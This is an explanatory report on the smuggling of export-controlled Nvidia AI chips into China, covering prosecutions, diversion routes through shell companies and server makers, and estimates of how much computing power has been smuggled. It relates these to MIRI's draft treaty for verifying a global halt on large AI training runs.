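# AI chip smuggling and what it suggests about black markets under a global halt

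## What is restricted now and what a global halt would restrict

AI chip smuggling is the illegal sale of advanced AI processors, mostly Nvidia's, to countries that US export law keeps them from, mainly China. The trade developed after the United States began restricting these chips in October 2022. Smugglers use shell companies, ship through third countries, and order servers that end up somewhere other than the address on the paperwork.

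Chip smuggling matters beyond the rivalry between Washington and Beijing. Some people who fear that advanced AI could escape human control want a worldwide halt to large-scale AI training, and their plans for verifying one depend on keeping track of the chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for such a halt, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit which argues that superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. Smuggling provides the closest available evidence on whether governments can keep track of AI chips, though it has taken place under rules very different from those MIRI proposes.

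### AI chips and the H100-equivalent

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor specialised for training and running AI models. Nvidia designs the vast majority of them. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates nearly all advanced logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. Two or three firms dominate the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the die in the finished package. Companies such as Dell and Supermicro build servers, often with eight chips each, and sell them to data centres. Control seems much easier at the top of this chain, where there are only a handful of factories, than at the bottom.

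Developers measure a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first model to take more than 10^25 FLOP, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft treaty puts the number of such models at about 30 as of 2025. One Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of that period, can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. It is faster at lower precision, but it is often idle while it waits for data. Scher and colleagues therefore assume 8-bit arithmetic at half the theoretical speed, or roughly 10^15 operations a second. At that rate, one H100 would need about 320 years to reach 10^25 FLOP, and 4,000 would need a month if fast links let them exchange results constantly. Frontier training, the training of the most capable models of the day, therefore takes thousands of chips working together, which is why people who want to limit it focus on the hardware.

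Analysts add up chips of different kinds by converting them into H100-equivalents (H100e), units of computing capacity equal to one H100. US regulators use a related measure, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each number it handles. The H100's TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824, so dividing a legal limit in TPP by 15,824 converts it to H100e. Neither measure includes memory, which also affects what a chip is good for. Scher and colleagues accept this simplification because they judge that speed matters more.

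### US controls from 2022 to December 2026

Export controls require a seller to get a licence before sending a product to certain countries or buyers, but they do not outlaw the product itself. The regulator announces in advance whether it will apply a "presumption of denial", which means applicants should expect a refusal, or "case-by-case review", which gives them a real chance. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, is the regulator for AI chips. Its rules cover re-export from a third country as well as the first shipment, so a resale in Malaysia can breach American law without breaking any Malaysian law.

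BIS imposed its first controls on AI chips for China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with versions for the Chinese market that stayed just inside the limits, and in October 2023 BIS changed the limits to cover those versions. Nvidia then designed the H20, another chip just under the limits. It has roughly a sixth of the computing power of Nvidia's H200, which is as fast as the H100 and has more memory. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence for the H20, which stopped its sale to China, and three months later it allowed Nvidia to resume sales, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

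In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide tiered licensing system and the most ambitious American scheme of these years. American industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster. A worldwide regime under one country's sole authority has therefore never been tried.

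In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in return for a 25% fee to the US government, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the terms in January 2026 in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. BIS now reviews applications to send a chip to China case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000, about 1.3 H100e, and its memory bandwidth is below a second limit. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must take samples from every shipment and test them in the United States, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone it gives remote access to. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, argued in a BIS statement that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology industry.

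In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Beijing did not allow the first deliveries, to the internet companies ByteDance and Tencent, until August, and it required its own import licences, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Most of each company's US-licensed allowance, reportedly up to 100,000 chips apiece, had to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026, then stopped shipping them. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, disclosed the stop on 17 November but did not explain it or say whether it was permanent, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping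 US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

Two days later BIS tightened the rules again. Until then a Chinese company that could not import a chip could often rent one in another country. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), anyone supplying chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know that it will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold, as Morrison Foerster explain, is an aggregate TPP of 12 million, which works out at about 758 H100e. Data centres that already served such customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. The same rule adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely places for diversion, the redirection of legally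 made and sold chips to a forbidden buyer or country. Qualifying American companies are exempt from that requirement. (The text has "super intelligence" where older rules have "artificial intelligence", after an executive order changed the government's vocabulary. It concerns the same sort of chip.)

In December 2026, a Chinese company that wants Nvidia's newest chips faces a presumption of denial. To buy H200s it needs both an American licence and Chinese permission, and Nvidia announced in November that it had stopped selling them. To rent more than 758 H100e abroad, it needs a provider that has a licence. These rules govern who may buy or rent the chips, but they don't cap the size of a training run, so an American laboratory can train a model as large as its budget allows.

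### MIRI's draft agreement

A halt would apply to that laboratory as much as to its Chinese competitors. Under MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025, the United States and China would lead a coalition open to all states, and no one in a member state could do a training run above 10^24 FLOP. Anyone planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to report it beforehand, open the code and data to inspection, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. Further training of models that predate the agreement could use at most 10^23 FLOP.

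The upper limit is below the roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in mid-2025. Scher and colleagues set the limit low on purpose because algorithms improve every year, getting more capability out of the same number of operations. They would also restrict research into such algorithms for the same reason.

Limits on training are hard to enforce if nobody can monitor the chips, so most of the draft's provisions concern hardware. Any set of AI chips above 16 H100e would count as a "covered chip cluster" and would have to sit in a declared facility under continuous monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compare a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would exceed the threshold. Owners would keep their chips. Big data centres could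 stay where they are, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger facility and use it remotely.

The cutoff of 16 H100e is a compromise. A cluster that size could reach the monitoring threshold in about a week but would need two years to reach the forbidden one, and very few individuals own that much hardware. Scher and colleagues admit that the cutoff will be hard to enforce. Under their treaty text, states would have 120 days to find and register every covered cluster, but the timetable in their appendix allows two years for clusters between 16 and 100 H100e. Smaller sets of chips would not be covered unless someone combined them, and governments would only have to make "reasonable efforts" to detect that.

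Tracking of new chips would start in the factory. Inspectors would follow the HBM and the logic dies through packaging, testing and assembly until the finished chips were in a declared facility, and any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Every later transfer would need 14 days' notice and the approval of the coalition's technical body. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction, so the repair trade could not be a source of untracked chips. Sales between parties, the states that have joined, would have a presumption of approval, while sales to non-parties would have a presumption of denial, much as sales of the newest chips to China do today.

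The two systems differ most in what an official has to know. An American export officer needs to know who is buying and where the chip is going, and after a lawful delivery the officer mostly relies on the buyer's word. The coalition would need to know where each cluster is at all times and what it is being used for.

### Three meanings of a global ban

People who talk about banning advanced AI worldwide can have quite different policies in mind, and the smuggler's business would differ under each.

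A *training ban*, which is MIRI's design, forbids large training runs but leaves chips legal under monitoring. Factories keep making AI chips, and data centres keep using them to run existing models. A black-market chip is then one that has dropped out of the register or never entered it, and it looks exactly like a legal one. Smugglers could also divert chips from the large legal stock.

A *production ban* would stop the manufacture of new AI chips. Scher and colleagues propose it as a fallback in case monitoring production and preventing smuggling prove infeasible. They acknowledge that a ban would carry less risk of diversion, but they prefer to avoid it because the world would lose the benefits of new chips. Inspectors would still have to check that factories were making only other kinds of chips. Existing AI chips would remain in use, but because they typically last only a few years,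 working ones would become scarcer and presumably more expensive.

An *ownership ban* makes possession itself illegal. MIRI's draft imposes one on non-parties by letting only parties own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Scher and colleagues also considered scrapping the parties' own chips and supply chain. A country that broke out of a training ban could use its existing data centres for forbidden work almost at once, whereas after an ownership ban it might need a decade or more to rebuild the industry. Scher and colleagues chose the more permissive course because they thought it better balanced political viability and effectiveness, and they relied on verification and the will to enforce it. An ownership ban would leave smugglers no legal trade in which to hide their chips, but it would also make every owner who failed to hand in a chip a potential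 supplier.

### Two inferences from smuggling

The United States has legal reach over nearly every advanced AI chip in the world, but restricted chips have still reached China. Scher and colleagues think it likely that smugglers had brought in between 100,000 and 1 million H100s by 2025, and *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up there. One reading of this record is that if controls aimed chiefly at one country leak this much, a ban that has to hold everywhere will leak too. The inference has some force, because these chips came from the same narrow supply chain that is supposed to make a halt enforceable, and knowing where they were made did not show where they went after the first sale. A halt might also make a hidden cluster more valuable, since its owner could train while competitors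 had stopped.

On the opposite reading, today's leaks depend on conditions that a worldwide ban would remove. Nvidia sells huge numbers of servers abroad, and no public authority records where each chip goes next. China has no obligation to help enforce American export law, and a Chinese company can install diverted chips in a data centre with ordinary staff and an ordinary electricity supply. Under MIRI's draft, China would be one of the two governments in charge of enforcement. Transferring chips without approval would be a violation in every member state, and any large unregistered data centre would be suspicious. Scher and colleagues add that the supply chain would be hard to copy in secret, so smugglers could not easily replace the supply that inspectors had cut off.

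This second argument is persuasive for chips that have not been made yet, because inspectors could count them as they leave the factory. It is less persuasive for chips already in circulation, some of which can be traced only as far as a shell company. It also relies on the assumption that the major governments would want the ban to work. Scher and colleagues themselves describe a state undermining its own search for chips as a significant challenge. Such a government would not need smugglers, because it could leave some of its own chips off the register.

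## How restricted chips leave legal supply chains

In the large cases known so far, smugglers bought AI chips rather than making them or stealing them from factories. Nvidia sold the chips lawfully, server makers built them into machines, and at some later sale a buyer lied about who would use the machines or where they would go. Prosecutors in the United States, Singapore and Taiwan have described enough of these sales to trace most of a server's route, although many of their claims are still allegations.

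### Who knows what at each sale

Nvidia usually sells its chips to companies that build servers, though some large customers buy from it directly. Nobody needs to lie in this first sale, because it is legal and the buyer is usually a well-known manufacturer. But Nvidia may have to rely on others to learn who owns the chips a year later.

The server maker has to know more, since it often ships the finished machine abroad. Its export compliance staff need to know who the end user is (the company that will run the server) and where the server will be installed. They learn this mostly from the customer's documents, and smugglers tell their most important lie in those documents. A company in Malaysia or Singapore, for example, declares itself the end user when it has already agreed to pass the servers on. Until BIS changed its rules in November 2026, exports of these chips to either country generally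 needed no licence, so a believable local buyer was enough.

Sellers also have to know who owns the buyer. A company whose ultimate parent is in China needs a licence even if it is located elsewhere, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). That requirement dates from November 2023. A buyer can therefore give its true address and still mislead the seller by hiding its owners.

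Some chips pass through a distributor or reseller before they leave the United States. A sale between American companies is not an export, so the reseller does not need an export licence and may know little about what the customer does next. The customer can simply lie and say the chips are for use in America.

The freight forwarder, which arranges the transport, sees boxes and shipping papers. If the papers describe the cargo as ordinary computer parts, an honest forwarder may not know that it is moving restricted chips, and a customs officer in the transit country may know even less. Other forwarders know that the chips are restricted. Prosecutors allege that in the largest American case, a logistics company repacked servers into unmarked boxes before sending them to China.

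The buyer at the end of the route has much less to hide. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the AI data research group Epoch AI, points out that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China, where dealers look for customers fairly openly. Epoch AI puts resale prices at up to 1.5 to 2 times what the server maker charged. One trader on its list handled about 2,000 chips that had cost roughly $50 million and sold for about $103 million.

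Payments move in the opposite direction to the chips, and they often contradict the paperwork. The claim that a server is bound for a Malaysian data centre is less convincing if the payment came from China. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026), a paper on tracking chips by radio, notes that investigators in several of these cases pieced together the route from shipping and payment records, months or years after the chips had gone.

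Smugglers have used two main routes through this chain. Some set up shell companies, which have little or no real business, to buy fairly small lots from resellers. Others order thousands of servers from the manufacturer through a company that runs data centres or appears to. A shell company mainly has to avoid attention, while a supposed data-centre operator has to explain why it needs so many servers and may have to show them to an auditor.

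### Shell companies and resellers

In November 2025, prosecutors charged four people with using Janford Realtor, of Tampa, Florida, to buy Nvidia chips for China. Janford was nominally a property company, but prosecutors say it never completed a property deal, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. Fortune (2025) reported that one of the four owned a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia's products, so the company had an alleged accomplice among legitimate sellers. According to Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, the group exported 400 A100s, the generation before the H100, through Malaysia and Thailand, and received $3.89 million from China. Agents stopped a later shipment of 50 H200s.

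Hao Global, a Texas company, worked on a larger scale. Dennis writes that its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, bought H100s and H200s from a supplier in North Carolina and shipped them abroad under descriptions such as "adapter modules". Hsu and the company pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export. The case became public that December as part of Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation in which the authorities seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips between October 2024 and May 2025. More than $50 million in payment for the chips came by wire transfer from China.

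Hsu's group exported or tried to export more than 7,000 chips, according to court documents obtained by CyberScoop. Epoch AI, working from the plea agreement, counts only 1,776 that are believed to have reached China, or about a quarter. Readers who see a headline figure of $160 million could easily assume that all of the chips arrived.

Prosecutors charged two other men in Operation Gatekeeper: Fanyue Gong, who owned a technology company in New York, and Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a large Beijing IT company. According to the complaint against Gong, his associates obtained chips through straw purchasers, who buy for someone else, and told sellers that the customers were in the United States or in countries that needed no licence. Workers at American warehouses then allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a nonexistent company. Yuan allegedly helped organise people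 to inspect the chips for a Hong Kong logistics company and agreed to tell them not to mention China. Both men were in custody awaiting proceedings when the department announced the case.

Gong's alleged scheme shows how little the original seller may know. The seller believed it was selling to an American customer, and it delivered to an American address. By the time anyone filled in an export form, the chips had a new name on them and the seller was no longer involved.

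Earthmade Computer, near Los Angeles, falls between the two routes. It was a working server business, not a shell, but it allegedly moved far more servers than Janford or Hao Global. The FBI arrested its owner, Greg Lui, on 1 October 2026 on charges of conspiring to violate export law, smuggling and conspiring to launder money. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), an FBI official says Lui allegedly sold the Chinese government hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of the technology. Rajaraman and colleagues write that the indictment covers servers with A100s and H100s, as well as two of Nvidia's high-end gaming chips.

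Prosecutors say that Lui and others sent the servers through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024, using false documents that named permitted end users. In one transaction, Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million and had them shipped from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur (Kovar, 2026, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*). A co-conspirator later told a Malaysian official that the servers had gone on to a buyer in China. Earthmade received more than $176 million in ten months from two Malaysian shipping companies. Shipping companies do not normally need hundreds of AI servers, so the payments might have raised questions long before the arrest. The case had not gone to trial by early December 2026.

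In an earlier, similar case, prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two Chinese nationals in August 2025 with sending Nvidia chips to China through forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia. According to Rajaraman and colleagues, the alleged exports ran from October 2022, when the first controls took effect, to July 2025.

### Large orders from apparent data-centre operators

The biggest case concerns servers from a manufacturer that the indictment does not name but that is widely believed to be Supermicro, a Californian company. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Supermicro co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who ran the company's Taiwan office, and a broker named Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun with conspiring to divert servers to China. Liaw and Chang allegedly told executives at a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use.

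The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes how servers reached China. The manufacturer shipped the servers, which were often assembled in the United States, to its facilities in Taiwan and then to a company in Southeast Asia identified as Company-1. A logistics company then sent them to China in unmarked boxes. The defendants and brokers with Chinese customers worked together closely throughout, using encrypted messages to discuss quantities and delivery addresses in China.

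In most diversion cases a customer lies to the manufacturer, but here prosecutors allege that senior people at the manufacturer, Supermicro, helped with the lie. They and Company-1's executives allegedly prepared false records naming Company-1 as the end user so that Supermicro's compliance staff would approve the orders. Those staff audited Company-1 in August 2025 and recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes. Prosecutors say the auditors were looking at non-working replicas and the real servers were already in China. Members of the group allegedly reused some of the replicas for a later inspection by the US Commerce Department.

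Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, a figure people often mistakenly quote as the amount smuggled. Prosecutors expressly allege that about $510 million worth reached China, all of it between late April and mid-May 2025. The true amount probably lies between the two. The indictment, as quoted by Epoch AI, states that Company-1 could not have stored or used so many servers and that most of them went to China. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth was diverted.

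Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea agreement requires him to testify if prosecutors ask, EconoTimes reports. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, while Chang remains at large. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Supermicro is not a defendant and that the company said in August its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme. Sun's plea is strong evidence that the diversion happened, but it does not establish what Liaw knew or did.

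American prosecutors have charged three other people over servers allegedly bound for China through Thailand. A purchase order in the indictment lists a model that matches one of Supermicro's, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*. Supermicro is not accused of wrongdoing in that case either.

In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading suppliers about who would end up with $390 million worth of servers. A country can bring such a charge even if it does not enforce American export law. Two entries in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions appear to cover the case, since their values add up to exactly $390 million: about 10,000 H100s worth $250 million, connected to a company called Aperia, and about 5,600 worth $140 million, connected to a man named Li Ming.

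Prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people on 24 August 2026, alleging that 74 of 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300, a newer and much faster chip than the H100, entered China, according to EconoTimes. Nvidia employees were reportedly among those indicted in what seems to be the same case (Dent, *Taiwan reportedly indicted NVIDIA employees for exporting prohibited AI servers to China*, 24 August 2026). If the allegations are true, smugglers have had help from inside both Nvidia and a server maker.

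### Megaspeed's missing chips

The second-largest alleged diversion on Epoch AI's list, after the Supermicro case, involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. The case has not led to any known criminal charge. A Bloomberg investigation quoted by Epoch AI reported that Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. That hardware contained at least 136,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI. When Nvidia catalogued the servers at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000 GPUs, which leaves about 50,000, more than a third of the total, unaccounted for.

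Nobody has proved that these chips went to China. Some could have been in storage or on their way to a site when Nvidia counted, and import records are not designed as an inventory. Epoch AI includes all 50,000 chips in its table of allegations, but its model allows for the possibility that none were diverted. Megaspeed seems to be a different company from the one that bought Supermicro's servers.

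C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, traced Megaspeed to a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. Personal ties do not establish that Megaspeed needed a licence. But if a parent company in China controlled it, shipments to Megaspeed could have broken American rules even if every chip had stayed in Malaysia.

Prosecutors say Company-1 had no capacity to use what it bought, so a close look at its business could have exposed the scheme. Megaspeed, by contrast, has data centres with tens of thousands of Nvidia chips. A company like that can plausibly explain almost any order, and an investigator would have to count its chips to learn whether some had left.

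### Diversion in public records

C4ADS also looked for smuggling without prosecutors' help, by searching trade data and Chinese government records for restricted Nvidia chips. In Southeast Asian trade data, it identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. In Chinese procurement records from July 2025 to January 2026, it found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million. Most buyers have ties to the Chinese government and its defence industry. The chips were usually a small part of a much larger contract and came through companies without the usual credentials.

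The 50 shipments are much smaller than those in the criminal cases. They average about $268,000 each, slightly less than Earthmade allegedly paid for a single server. Prosecutors say Company-1 sent $510 million worth of servers to China in the spring of 2025, which is 38 times the value of all 50 shipments combined.

| Case | Value | What the value counts | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | $2.5 billion | All servers sold to Company-1 | About 80,000 |
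| Supermicro, spring 2025 | $510 million | Servers allegedly sent to China in a few weeks | Not given |
| Singapore | $390 million | Servers in the fraud case | About 15,600 |
| Earthmade | Over $300 million | Servers allegedly smuggled | Not given |
| Hao Global | At least $160 million | Successful and attempted exports | Over 7,000 |
| C4ADS, trade data | $13.4 million | 50 shipments | Not given |
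| Janford | $3.89 million | Payments from China | 400 |
| C4ADS, procurement | $1.7 million | Purchases by universities and institutes | 56 |

The chip counts for Supermicro and Singapore are Epoch AI's estimates. The values measure different things, so adding them up can mislead. Dennis's total of $974 million for four of the American cases, for example, combines servers said to have reached China, attempted exports and, for Janford, payments received.

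C4ADS considers its own figures almost certainly too low, which is plausible because it counted only chips that the records mentioned explicitly. A search for Nvidia chips would have missed Hao Global's "adapter modules" and any servers that a forwarder had declared as generic parts. Searches of public records work best on people who describe their cargo truthfully, and the larger smugglers have good reason not to. But procurement records identify institutions that bought the chips, whereas the indictments follow shipments out of the supply chain and usually end with an unnamed customer in China.

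### Legal chips and middlemen

Every chip in these cases was legal when it left the factory and was lawfully sold at least once. The cases differ in how far the chips travelled before the crime began. The servers that went to Company-1 were allegedly part of a conspiracy from the moment they were ordered, so the last clearly lawful sale was that of Nvidia's chips to the server maker. Hao Global's chips passed through at least one more ordinary sale, at the supplier in North Carolina. An inspector could have counted all of these chips at the factory and still lost track of them, because the lies came later. MIRI's draft agreement would require approval for every later transfer, but officials would also have to find out whether each buyer was what it claimed to be.

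The large cases also ran through middlemen. Brokers found the customers, and companies outside China placed the orders or received the goods. The Chinese organisation that wanted the chips rarely appears in the first purchase. Epoch AI found middlemen in every known diversion case it examined, and believes most smuggled chips pass through them.

This calls for some caution, because investigators do not see a random sample of smuggling. A broker has to look for clients, and every new client is another person who might talk to a journalist or the police. A Chinese company that secretly set up its own foreign buyer and kept the chips would not need to advertise. Epoch AI expects such schemes to account for a small share of the trade, but acknowledges that they are harder for journalists to find.

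## How many chips have been smuggled into China

Nobody has counted the restricted chips in China. Epoch AI's tally of public allegations for 2024 and 2025 comes to about 282,000 H100e, but it omits undetected schemes and may include chips that never arrived. Epoch AI also built the most detailed model of the total, which gives an estimate of about 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, though half or twice that number would still be within its range. Inspectors enforcing a halt would start with similar uncertainty about how many chips they had to find.

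There are two ways to estimate how many chips have been smuggled into China. One counts servers outside China that are known or alleged to have left legal supply chains, then scales up the count to allow for undetected smuggling. The other multiplies the number of dealers inside China by the number of chips each one sells. Both methods should give roughly the same answer, because a smuggled chip normally has to leave a lawful owner and then reach a Chinese buyer. Neither counts chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

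### Three published estimates

Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. They wrote for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The range they thought had a 90% chance of containing the true number ran from under 20,000 to nearly 800,000. In October 2023, the same researchers had thought there was about an even chance that a concerted effort would bring in more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Their later central estimate was eleven times as high, mainly because journalists had found a much bigger trade in the meantime.

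ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds its own estimate of 312,000 H100e for 2025 to the 140,000 for 2024, for a total of 452,000. Epoch AI, which published its own estimate on 29 April 2026, dates this article to April 2025. That must be a mistake for around April 2026, because the article covers all of 2025 and takes into account the Supermicro indictment of March 2026.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100e | 90% range in H100e |
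|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 | 176,000 to 565,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 | 189,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

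Epoch AI made some of the conversions in the table, including the H100e figures for Grunewald and Fist and ChinaTalk's two-year chip count. Grunewald and Fist assumed that about a third of the chips were A100s, which are much slower than H100s, but ChinaTalk counted each of their chips as a full H100e. With Grunewald and Fist's mix, ChinaTalk's total would be about 415,000. ChinaTalk's two-year range is the sum of the two low ends and the sum of the two high ends, so it would be a true 90% interval only if the errors in both years went the same way.

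Epoch AI's estimate in H100e is higher than the others mostly because it assumes that smugglers carried faster chips, since its chip count is not much higher. It assumes that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, whose B200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. It estimates that the number of smuggled chips rose by two-thirds between 2024 and 2025, while their computing capacity tripled.

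### Scaling up the known cases

Epoch AI's export-side model starts with the 282,000 H100e alleged to have been smuggled. The servers Supermicro sold to Company-1 (about 141,000 H100e) and the chips Nvidia could not find at Megaspeed (about 111,000) make up about 90% of that total. The model counts between half and all of Company-1's servers, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. Using the midpoints of those ranges reduces the total to about 190,000. The model also assumes that the reporting in general is about 80% accurate, which lowers the estimate to roughly 152,000.

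The last step is to divide by the detection rate, the share of smuggled chips that ever becomes known to investigators or journalists. If a quarter of them come to light, every known chip stands for four. Epoch AI's central figure is about 25%, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. The choice has an enormous effect:

| Detection rate | Total from all 282,000 alleged H100e | Total from 152,000 after discounts |
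|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 610,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |

Dividing the alleged capacity by 25% gives 1.1 million H100e, about twice the model's median of 530,000. Most of the gap comes from the discounts, which remove nearly half of the alleged capacity before the division. The rest seems to come from the model's exact range of detection rates, which Epoch AI reports inconsistently. Its main text gives 10% to 80%, while a footnote gives 10% to 60% with a median of 24.5%.

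The model probably uses an upper limit of 80% for the detection rate, because that limit reproduces Epoch AI's published results better than 60% does. If the detection rate follows a lognormal distribution, a lopsided bell curve often used for quantities that cannot fall below zero, its median is the square root of the product of the two limits. That is 24.5% for limits of 10% and 60%, which matches the footnote, and 28% for 10% and 80%. Dividing 152,000 by 28% gives about 540,000, and including the other uncertainties gives a range of about 180,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI reports 530,000 and the same range. With an upper limit of 60%, the median would be about 620,000 and the low end about 230,000. The model's typical detection rate is therefore probably a little higher than the 25% Epoch AI states.

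This discrepancy moves the median by only about 15%. More seriously, nobody has measured the detection rate for smuggled chips. For its central figure, Epoch AI draws on research into tax evasion, about 25% of which is detected, and corporate fraud, about 33% of which is detected. No one can randomly sample smuggled chips the way a tax authority can audit random taxpayers to learn how many of them cheat.

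Epoch AI chose these comparisons over drug smuggling, where it thinks less is detected, because smugglers who buy servers leave invoices and bank transfers behind. Catching them once can therefore expose their earlier deals. In the Supermicro case, for example, one investigation uncovered two years of purchases. The argument applies less clearly to someone who did a single large deal and then closed the shell company.

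One big case can also change the estimate a great deal. Without the Supermicro indictment, the same steps would have produced a median of about 240,000 H100e, less than half the published figure, even though the servers had been shipped long before prosecutors announced the case. ChinaTalk was still preparing its own estimate when the Supermicro news broke, and it raised its figure for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e. In principle, a modeller who knew of fewer cases should assume a lower detection rate, and the two changes would cancel out, but in practice nobody would have known how much lower to set the rate.

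### Counting the sellers

The Chinese side of the estimate comes from Grunewald and Fist, who took the number of vendors mainly from the press. The Wall Street Journal found about 70 sellers advertising restricted Nvidia chips in July 2024 and verified 25 of them. Grunewald and Fist's own search of three Chinese online marketplaces found a similar number. Some of those sellers may have had no chips to sell or may have run several shops, and large dealers may not have advertised. Grunewald and Fist therefore assumed that the true number could be half or double, and used a range of 38 to 150.

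The estimate uses a range of 17 to 1,000 chips a month for sales per vendor. The geometric means of the two ranges are about 75 vendors and 130 chips a month each, which gives roughly 118,000 chips a year, or about 84% of the final estimate of 140,000.

The sales figure is the less certain of the two. News reports suggested an average of about 200 chips per vendor a year, which is the bottom of the range. If 75 vendors had each sold that many, the total for 2024 would have been only 15,000. Grunewald and Fist went higher because reporters also described single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. They acknowledge that journalists are more likely to hear about large orders, but add that the most professional smugglers may have escaped the press altogether. Their estimate therefore depends heavily on a few big dealers being typical of others that nobody has interviewed.

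Grunewald and Fist also looked at how much stock sellers claimed to have. They found 57 listings for servers and 75 for individual cards. Where sellers gave a quantity, it averaged about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing, which implies nearly 100,000 chips in total if the other listings were similar. This is weak confirmation, because only some sellers, all on Baidu Tieba, gave a quantity, and dealers have a motive to exaggerate. Some listings were probably fake or for counterfeit goods. Grunewald and Fist treat the listings mainly as evidence that a market exists.

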